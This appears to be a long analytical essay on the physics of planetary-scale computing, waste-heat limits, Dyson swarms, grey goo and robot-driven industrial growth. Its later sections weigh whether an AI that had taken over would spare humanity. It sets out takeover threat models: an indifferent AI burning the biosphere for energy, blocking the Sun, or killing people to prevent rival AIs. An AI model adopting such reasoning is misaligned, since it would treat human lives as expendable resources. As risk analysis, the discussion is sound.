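Quantum mechanics sets a speed limit for every computer. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that differs reliably from the one before, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind. A computer can therefore carry out at most

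2E/πħ operations per second,

and it makes no difference whether one very fast part does all the work or a trillion slow parts share it. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. By E = mc², a kilogram of anything contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

No machine anyone could build would come near this. In an ordinary computer, almost all of that energy is in the mass of the atoms and isn't used for computing. To use it, the machine would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, at about a billion degrees. Correcting its errors would also produce heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, this one-kilogram computer would have to take in and get rid of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the entire output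 of the Sun.

Lloyd also estimates how fast matter could compute while staying intact. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Nobody knows how to build such a computer either, but it is close to computronium in Yudkowsky's sense.

### What it costs to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. The information in an erased bit can't simply vanish. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat, and the minimum amount is

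kT ln 2 joules per bit,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that.

These amounts are tiny, but Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter does so many operations that it would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts if each one erased a bit at room temperature. That is 166 times the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, which is about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts according to Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. All of that sunlight could power about six grams of the matter.

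A computer can get around Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, as in the invertible machines that Margolus wanted. In principle, such a computer can recover the energy it uses for each step. In practice, it still has to erase information when it corrects errors, because correction turns several possible wrong states into the same right one. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, adds that the computer would also use energy to repair itself and to take in information from a world that doesn't run backwards, but he expects its energy needs to be fairly modest. If he is right, a given supply of power could run far more matter than six grams, which is probably the best physical argument for using much of a planet for computing.

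### How much material, and how much heat

Covering the Earth takes very little of the Earth. Suppose that an AI spreads solar collectors and computers over the whole surface, oceans included, at 10 kilograms per square metre. The total is

5.1 × 10¹⁴ × 10 = 5.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms,

or slightly less than a billionth of the planet's mass. Some of the necessary elements might be scarce, as Gans pointed out about the metals in paperclips. But Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that very advanced technology could recover even scattered minerals if it spent enough energy, which would turn every shortage of materials into a shortage of energy. The energy then becomes heat, and Pueyo expects this heat to limit growth whether the power comes from nuclear fusion or from solar stations in space.

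A warmer surface radiates more, so if machines release extra heat, the planet warms until the outgoing radiation catches up. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

Here T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature (288 K, or 15 °C), S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3), and Q is the machines' heat in watts per square metre of surface. For Q = 10, the fraction inside the brackets is 40/952, or 0.042. The fourth root of 1.042 is about 1.0103, so the planet warms by 1.03 per cent of 288, or 3 degrees.

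The last column of the table starts from the electricity that data centres used in 2025. TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* gives the International Energy Agency's figure of 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 billion watts.

| Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Total power (watts) | Warming (degrees) | Doublings from data centres' 2025 use |
|---|---|---|---|
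| 0.04 (all human energy use today) | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.01 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 26 | 19.8 |

Today's waste heat hardly matters, and greenhouse gases warm the planet far more. Data centres' energy use could double 8.5 times, reaching what all of humanity uses now, and their heat would still be barely noticeable. Another eight doublings would cause serious warming, and 3.3 more after that would be catastrophic.

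Balbi and Lingam treat rapid warming of about 6 degrees as one danger point, because ecological models suggest it could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. By the formula, this warming takes 20 watts per square metre, reached after 17.5 doublings. At 12 degrees, which takes 42 watts per square metre, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. Their final threshold is 42 degrees of warming, when the planet could begin to lose its water to space. That takes 172 watts per square metre, about three doublings beyond the 6-degree threshold.

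The real warming would probably be worse, because the formula leaves out melting ice, changes in cloud, and the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam regard their result as an underestimate. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists usually expect this to warm the Earth by about 3 degrees in the long run. At that rate, 10 watts per square metre would cause more than 7 degrees of warming rather than 3. This is a big difference for anyone living through it, but it moves the danger points by little more than one doubling of the heat released.

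The amount of heat added also depends on the source of the power. Solar panels on the ground use energy that was arriving anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collect. Covering the entire planet with them would still warm it by about 27 degrees, and nothing could grow underneath. An AI might also cool the planet with orbiting sunshades. This would help the machines more than the people because, as Freitas points out, giant sunshades would devastate photosynthesis.

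Freitas sets a stricter limit of about 10¹⁵ watts for all the machines on Earth, to protect the climate and existing ecosystems. He was thinking of microscopic robots that give off about ten million watts per cubic metre while they work. At that rate, 100 million cubic metres of them, or a cube less than half a kilometre on each side, would reach the limit.

### Why a solid planet is a poor shape

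A computer in space can lose heat only through its surface, and a sphere has less surface for its volume than any other shape. The Earth has about half a square millimetre of surface for every cubic metre of volume. A cubic metre of material rolled into sheets one millimetre thick would have 2,000 square metres of surface, counting both sides.

Sandberg works out how large a spherical computer can get before it overheats. If it gives off P watts per cubic metre and its surface can stand a temperature of T, its largest possible radius is

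r = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is the constant in the law of thermal radiation, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With a surface at 1,000 K, hot enough to glow red, a sphere giving off one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of at most 170 kilometres. A sphere the size of the Earth could give off only 0.027 watts per cubic metre. A resting person gives off about 50,000 times as much for the same volume.

Even that small amount of heat would have trouble getting out. If the sphere were solid diamond, which conducts heat about five times as well as copper, and had no other cooling, its centre would be some 90 million degrees hotter than its surface, according to the formula for heat conduction. The diamond would melt long before then, so the builders would need to pump coolant through the whole planet. They could add radiators to increase the surface area. Sandberg suggests a ring of huge sails in orbit with pipes running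 down to the ground, which would put much of the computer outside the sphere.

The weight of a large sphere is less of a problem. Sandberg estimates that a diamond sphere could support its own weight up to a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, more than the Earth's 6,370.

He also sketches a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Zeus uses reversible circuits and runs at 4 K to keep errors rare. It performs up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second on just 10¹⁰ watts. The design suggests how much computing a planet's worth of matter might support, although the processors form a surface layer only 1,350 metres thick and the interior consists of cables.

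For work that erases a lot of information, a swarm around the Sun does much better. Sandberg's version, Uranos, erases 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second, about 30 trillion times as many as Zeus, which erases 2.6 × 10³². (Sandberg puts the ratio at 10²², which doesn't match his own numbers.) Part of the gap exists because Zeus is designed to run cold. At room temperature and with enough power, it could erase about 1.6 × 10³⁸ bits per second, still nearly 50 million times fewer than Uranos.

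The main advantage of a planet is that its parts are close together. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, whereas a signal between two distant parts of Uranos takes 11 minutes on average. An AI might therefore keep some computers close together for problems that it can't split into independent pieces. It wouldn't need the Earth's interior for this, because a signal can travel round the surface to the far side in about 0.07 seconds.

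### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put computers in space, though much smaller ones. In October 2025, Elon Musk proposed launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). That would add 100 gigawatts every year, nearly twice the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. His company SpaceX has since applied for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

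Orbit offers nearly continuous sunlight, but cooling is difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. BGR's *The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers* calls cooling one of the biggest physical problems, because the radiators need a very large surface.

A thin, flat satellite already has a large surface. A black panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides, far enough from the Earth that the planet's heat is negligible, absorbs 1,360 watts per square metre. It warms up until it radiates the same amount, at about 58 °C. Using some of that energy to run chips on the back doesn't change the panel's average temperature, because the electricity turns into heat in the same place. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which a single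 panel holds the solar cells and serves as the radiator. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead propose stringing computers and solar panels along a tether, with 2 to 20 megawatts of computing in each structure. In both designs, the collecting and cooling surfaces can grow in proportion to the computer, unlike the surface of a solid ball.

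Cost is a bigger obstacle for now. TechTarget cites a model by Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries, in which a one-gigawatt data centre costs $51.1 billion over its first five years in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. It also reports an estimate by Google researchers that power in orbit costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year at today's prices, compared with $570 to $3,000 for a data centre in the United States. If launches cost $200 per kilogram, which the researchers consider plausible by the mid-2030s, the orbital figure would fall to about $810. Google's earlier paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), also found that power could cost about as much in orbit as on the ground at that launch price. Musk expected space to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years, but SpaceX warns investors in a filing that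 such projects "may not achieve commercial viability".

An AI that ran the world's industry wouldn't have to pay market prices, but it would still need energy and materials for rockets. Lifting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 3.3 × 10⁷ joules. A satellite that met Musk's target of 100 watts per kilogram would collect that much energy per kilogram in four days. Real rockets use many times the minimum, so a satellite might take months to collect as much energy as its launch used, but no physical law prevents this.

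The existing projects are weak evidence about what an AI would do. Starcloud, the start-up that pioneered the idea, launched its first satellite with an Nvidia chip only in 2025, and the larger planned projects have not been built. They do show that people who simply want more computing are already looking beyond the Earth. These people want sunlight, fewer limits on growth and somewhere to release heat, rather than more rock.

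### The Sun's whole output

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, over two billion times as much as reaches the Earth. An AI could capture it with a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere has an area of

4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ square metres.

At one kilogram per square metre, the swarm would have a mass of 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms, about 85 per cent of Mercury's. The Earth has enough mass for 21 such swarms, but one would already intercept all the Sun's light.

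This result depends heavily on how light the collectors are. At 10 kilograms per square metre, the swarm would need nearly half the Earth's mass. The AI could build the swarm closer to the Sun, where the same light passes through a smaller area. At Mercury's distance, a swarm of these heavier collectors would need about 1.3 times the mass of Mercury. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. He also finds little or no benefit in nesting one shell inside another, an arrangement known in science fiction as a Matrioshka brain.

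If the AI already had all the Sun's energy and tried to do more computing, matter would become scarce again. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, and a shell farther from the Sun is colder. Halving the shell's temperature would let the AI erase roughly twice as many bits, but the shell would have to be four times as far away. It would need 16 times as much material, or about three quarters of the Earth's mass at one kilogram per square metre. Sandberg calculates that the most productive shell would run at 6 K, with a radius of 6.8 × 10¹⁴ metres. At the same thickness it would weigh nearly three times as much as the Sun, and he dismisses it as impractical.

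An AI might also want a lot of matter for memory, since a bit can be stored without using power. These are reasons to use a planet's mass, but they don't favour the Earth in particular. Sandberg estimates that the Solar System contains 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter, excluding the Sun and all hydrogen and helium. The Earth is about 3.5 per cent of that.

### Taking the Earth apart

To take apart a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, an AI would have to overcome the ball's own gravity, which takes

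3GM²/5R ≈ 2.2 × 10³² joules,

where G is the gravitational constant. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the Earth's core is denser than the rest.) The Sun gives off this much energy in about six and a half days. The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 41 million years to supply it, even if none went to waste.

Per kilogram the cost is surprisingly low, at about 3.8 × 10⁷ joules, somewhat less than burning a kilogram of petrol releases. The trouble is the number of kilograms. To get through them in any reasonable time, an AI would need a power source far greater than the Earth's sunlight, and the obvious one is a Dyson swarm. It would need material for the swarm first, and Mercury is much cheaper to take apart, at about a seventh of the energy per kilogram. Small asteroids cost almost nothing to dismantle. (How fast any of this could happen depends mostly on how quickly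 machines can build more machines.)

### Which of the four claims physics supports

Physics permits all four claims about the Earth, including whole-planet conversion, but it doesn't give an AI equally good reasons for them.

If an industry keeps growing on the Earth's surface, its heat alone will eventually make the planet uninhabitable (step 1), even if the AI doesn't intend this.

An AI would also have a reason to convert the Earth's surface (step 2), because sunlight falls on the surface and heat leaves from it. But the amount of heat the surface can radiate limits how much computing the Earth can support. Even if the whole surface glowed at 1,000 K, it could radiate only about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, roughly one thirteen-millionth of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted much more power than that would have to build in space, so the physical case is strongest for converting other parts of the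 Solar System (step 4). Whether the AI would leave the Earth alone while doing so depends on its motives.

The case for converting the whole planet (step 3) is the weakest. The rock beneath the surface would mainly be useful after the AI had run short of easier material elsewhere. Reversible computers, very cold computers and enormous memories could each make it run short sooner. Unless one of these mattered a great deal, taking the Earth apart would be one of the last things an AI did to get more computing power.

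## How fast could machines convert the biosphere or the planet?

The speed of conversion depends mainly on how long a set of machines takes to build another set like itself. If one machine makes a copy every year, and so do all the copies, there are about a thousand machines after ten years and a million after twenty. If copying takes a day, there are a million within three weeks.

People who write about such growth have two very different technologies in mind. One is Drexler's grey goo, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves molecule by molecule. The other is ordinary industry with robots in place of workers.

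### Grey goo

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* warned that artificial "bacteria" might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to work out how long it would really take. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.)

His basic replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. He estimates that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines made largely of diamond-like material. Starting from a single replicator, that takes

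log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 109 doublings,

or about three hours.

Practical obstacles would slow this down. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need nearly a month to reach the other side of the world, although a million evenly spaced starting points would cut this to 40 minutes. The designs Freitas considers also need more sulphur than living things contain, so each copy could take up to 41 times as long to make. Even at that rate, 109 doublings would take about five days.

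Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that the replicators give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter they convert. He puts the total mass of living matter at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting all of it releases 5 × 10²³ joules. In his version of the Earth's heat balance, about 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts of extra heat warms the surface by 4 °C, which he thought climate scientists would notice at once. If the replicators stay at that limit, they need

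5 × 10²³ / 9.7 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Faster replicators make the planet hotter. At a rate that raises the average surface temperature to 27 °C, they can grow from 0.001% of the mass of living matter to all of it in about seven months. Freitas concludes that the heat from fast replicators would make them detectable, and that people watching for them would have time to respond.

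He rules out rock as fuel because it contains too little usable energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust supplies at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, and his machines need at least 100,000. Sunlight doesn't reach underground, and the heat rising from the Earth's interior is very weak. Grey goo would therefore stop after consuming the biosphere, which is about a billionth of the planet's mass. This reasoning applies only to machines that get their energy from the material they consume. An AI that brought in power from solar collectors could use rock as well.

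### How much warning would there be?

Freitas's estimate of 20 months is probably too long. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure, which would cut the time to ten months. Freitas also applies Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine to all living matter, though less than a quarter of that matter would end up as machine. Correcting for both brings the time down to a little over two months.

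Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, raised another objection to the 20-month figure. He argued that it applies only if the replicators try to convert the whole biosphere unnoticed, and that people would notice long before the end, regardless of any rise in temperature. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was far too wasteful, since plants use only 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month case would take about three weeks.

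McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, pointed out that replicators could kill living things without turning them into machines. They might convert a tenth of what they ate and chop up the rest, which would release much less heat and let the destruction spread perhaps ten times faster. Combining this with Finney's more efficient replicators would cut the seven months to about two days. At that speed, the shortage of sulphur might limit the replicators more than heat would.

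Both critics also doubted that detection was the hard part. People often detect wildfires and invasions early and still fail to stop them. Freitas's proposed defence includes about 10²¹ tiny robots that inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney replied that building these robots would take far more advanced technology than building the replicators they were meant to catch.

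I think the critics are right about the warning time. Freitas's calculation shows that energy and heat limit any replicator, but too loosely to protect people. Early warning would be of little use after an AI takeover anyway, because people would no longer control anything they could use to respond.

### Could anyone build them?

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody could build a machine that places atoms one at a time. He said it would need several "fingers" to control everything near the reaction, and there isn't room for them at that scale. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes and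 ribosomes do in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make.

Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so any general proof that such machines are impossible must be wrong. But cells don't make diamond or digest every kind of living matter, and it is unclear whether a machine could do both and copy itself in minutes. Freitas himself thought such replicators would take long, deliberate effort to build and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

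There may also be little reason to make free-roaming replicators. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't require them. A factory bolted to a desk could make products, including parts for more factories, from purified chemicals that don't occur in nature. It couldn't move around or use leaves as raw material. They accepted that someone could still build grey goo on purpose, though with great difficulty, but considered new weapons a more serious danger.

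Molecular manufacturing was still speculative in 2026. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop it within a year or two. Epoch AI replies that people have thought hard about how capable such AIs might be, but hardly at all about how difficult the technology is. Cotra's estimate is mostly a guess until someone studies that difficulty.

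### Factories that build factories

Robot-run industry needs no new chemistry. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, describes growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, and their factories build more robots and factories. The third stage, which may never happen, is molecular manufacturing.

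The note estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, whose physical capital is worth about twice the value they add each year, so their factories could reproduce themselves in roughly two years. Running day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but counting the factories needed to make the robots raises the estimate to about a year.

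Growth might then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast robots could multiply. Epoch AI considers the fruit fly comparison weak evidence, because nobody knows whether it applies to machines. Forethought's other argument, an extrapolation from past declines in manufacturing costs, is no stronger. In its most aggressive version, the number of robots doubles in less than a second, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far.

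Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, has a firmer basis. He uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds how much equipment each one needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into further growth. With factories running at close to full capacity, the rate is 0.788 per year, so the economy doubles in

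ln 2 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years.

If people consume part of the output, it takes about two years. Poorer ores slow growth only slightly. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Today's economy also has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow this fast, and Binder thinks shifting toward heavy industry would take several years.

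Commenters on his post questioned whether chip factories could expand that quickly, because the most advanced ones are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy would need, but he hadn't studied them in detail. Another commenter asked who would buy twice as many goods every year. That question matters for an economy that serves people, but an AI that wanted more computers would create the demand itself.

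The same distinction matters for other objections. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider nine reasons why AI might not bring explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. After a takeover, regulation would no longer matter, but the bottlenecks would. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic points out that earlier transformative technologies did not produce explosive growth, but none of those technologies could replace human workers in every job, as Binder assumes AI can.

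Robots are a long way from this today. Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been produced, and the most recent doubling of the world's robots of all kinds took six years. Binder says that humanoid robots still cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that current models may lack the necessary dexterity and intelligence. He expects advanced AI to solve those problems, so his growth rates describe what could happen afterwards and don't predict when it would start.

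### Nine doublings to the heat limit

Humanity's present energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the first of Balbi and Lingam's danger points, 6 degrees of warming, comes at about 10¹⁶. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(10¹⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.

How long nine doublings take depends on the technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system to grow as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy that went into making them, but this system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days. Once he includes the factories and transport delays, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

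| Doubling time | Assumption | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Present methods, with some output consumed | 18 years |
| 1 year | Present methods, with nearly everything reinvested | 9 years |
| 1 month | Binder's solar design, slow case | 9 months |
| 10 days | Binder's solar design, fast case | 3 months |

The last two rows are much more speculative than the first two. They assume that everything else keeps pace with energy, and Binder suspects that robots and chips might not. His design also relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale.

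Growth also might not stay exponential for nine doublings. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that growth is exponential only while the machines have enough materials, energy and space, can get rid of their waste, and don't break down too fast. On a flat surface, machines in the middle of a group soon run out of room, and only those at the edge can keep making copies. Starting in many separate places delays this, but the groups eventually meet.

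A solar-powered industry would run out of land before it reached the heat limit. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is 8.4 doublings above his figure for present energy use, 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. One doubling earlier, the panels would cover half the land. Farming could fail at about that point, depending on which half they covered.

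If the machines ran on nuclear fusion, their heat would be the first danger, and it would arrive with little warning. Three doublings before the danger point, it would warm the planet by only about 0.8 degrees. If industry doubled every year, the remaining 5 degrees would follow within three years, not counting the time the oceans took to warm up.

### Taking Mercury apart

Once an industry has filled the Earth's surface, it can keep growing only by moving into space. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm. (The title refers to their estimate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy within reach.) They assume that machines can automate any task, including building more machines. They also assume that:

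1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable energy.
2. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into waste.
4. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

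Under these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

The process is fast because each collector supplies enough energy to launch the material for many more. One square kilometre of collector near Mercury receives about 9 × 10⁹ watts of sunlight. A thirtieth of that goes into launches, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, which lifts about 5 billion kilograms in five years. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for nearly 700 square kilometres. Six such rounds complete the swarm. If each round produced only a tenth as much, the swarm would take nine rounds, or about 45 years. The total time therefore depends more on the assumed five-year delay per round than on the efficiency of the machines, and the paper gives no detailed design that would achieve that delay.

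Heat is a more serious problem. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that, towards the end, a large share of the Sun's output would be going to one small planet. If all of that energy became heat, Mercury's surface would reach about 97,000 K, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. If half the energy lifted material and half became heat, which is a more generous assumption than Armstrong and Sandberg's, a surface at 4,000 K could shed heat fast enough for machines to take Mercury apart in about 50 years. At 2,000 K, near the melting point of the planet's rock, it would take about 850 years.

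An AI might avoid the problem by making thinner collectors, which would need less material from Mercury, or by mining asteroids, which are spread out and cool more easily. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future* re-ran the model with asteroids and other variations, and thinks Mercury is unlikely to be disassembled.

The same calculation gives longer times for the Earth. Removing all of its material against gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, roughly 120 times as much as for Mercury, but the surface that radiates the heat is only about seven times larger. If half the energy became heat, removal would take some 940 years at a surface temperature of 4,000 K and 15,000 years at 2,000 K. More efficient launchers that turned only 5 per cent of the energy into heat would cut the 940 years to about 50, but they would have to work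 at 4,000 K, which is hot enough to boil iron.

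## Would an AI spare people if sparing them cost almost nothing?

Mercury and the asteroids are easier to mine than the Earth, and nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth. An AI seeking computing power could therefore get almost all it wanted and leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big* to answer this argument, which he often hears from "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster).

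He doesn't dispute the astronomy. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the planet catches this share of the Sun's light:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Yudkowsky compares this to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault would never miss it, but nobody should expect him to send $77 to a stranger just because he is rich. He could give $77 to about two billion causes before he ran out of money, and there are far more possible causes than that. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would lose a tiny amount by leaving them their sunlight and gain nothing.

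If an AI did want people to live, keeping them alive would take very little of the Solar System's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Even with today's farms, factories and cars, humanity uses only about 50 parts in a quadrillion.

But leaving the Earth alone would take some deliberate effort. Because the Sun is much wider than the Earth, a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap that looks as wide as the Sun's disc from the Earth. That gap would let through about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, unless more collectors farther out caught the light that missed the Earth. In Arnault's terms, the price rises from $77 to about $2.3 million. The swarm would also give off everything it absorbed as infrared radiation. With the gap open, the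 Earth would receive roughly twice its present energy and would warm by tens of degrees. If the AI wanted to prevent this, it could put up mirrors or send its heat in other directions, and either would take only a small share of its resources.

### Why people couldn't simply trade with it

Another hopeful argument relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and 10,000 to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. She uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 it would need to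 make the video.

The AI saves 10 joules by trading, but if it takes the person's 10,000 joules instead, it can make 500 videos. Robbery is worth a thousand times as much to it as trade. The principle of comparative advantage doesn't rule robbery out, because the example assumes that each side keeps its own energy. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) makes the same point, that a party that can force people to work, or take what they own, doesn't have to pay them.

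Even an AI that respected property might not pay people enough to live on. A person needs about 8.6 million joules of food a day, and growing that food takes far more energy in sunlight. If an AI could do a person's daily work for one million joules, it would never pay her more than that, so she would starve on her wages. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* discusses an online tool that correctly shows people would still have useful work if AIs were better at everything. But useful work doesn't guarantee a living wage, because comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out.

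People who own land, shares or power stations could live off those instead of wages, which would help a great deal in an economy where courts enforce property rights. After an AI takeover, ownership would protect them only if the AI chose to respect it.

### How an indifferent AI could kill people

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gives three reasons why an AI that cared nothing about people would kill them. The general idea, he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, is that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends.

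Soares's first reason is that living things contain energy. He recalls, without having checked the calculation recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for an average square metre of land. At 38 megajoules per kilogram, all the carbon in the biosphere would yield

5.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3.8 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.1 × 10²² joules.

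That is as much energy as humanity now uses in 33 years, which could really help an AI early in its industrial expansion. But the Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in 33 hours. Once the AI had large solar collectors, it would gain very little by burning the forests.

Soares's second reason is that an AI could kill everyone without touching the Earth, by blocking the Sun. He expects the biosphere to freeze, but it might not, because a swarm blocking the Sun from inside the Earth's orbit would give off the Sun's energy as infrared, enough to keep the dark planet at about 5 °C. People would still starve, because crops can't grow in infrared light.

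The third reason is that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might become a rival. Soares thinks taking humanity apart would probably be easier than guarding against everything it might build. But guarding people would also take few resources. An AI could assign several intelligent drones to each person, and the drones might use little more energy than the person's own body. The AI would also have vastly more computing power than any rival that people could train on Earth. It is uncertain how much safer this would make the AI, since nobody knows how well a much larger AI can contain a smaller one. But if sparing people would take only a billionth of the AI's resources in total, even a slight risk from a rival could matter more to the AI than those resources.

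### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. But he thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident that everyone would die, because sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for sparing them could lead an AI to do it.

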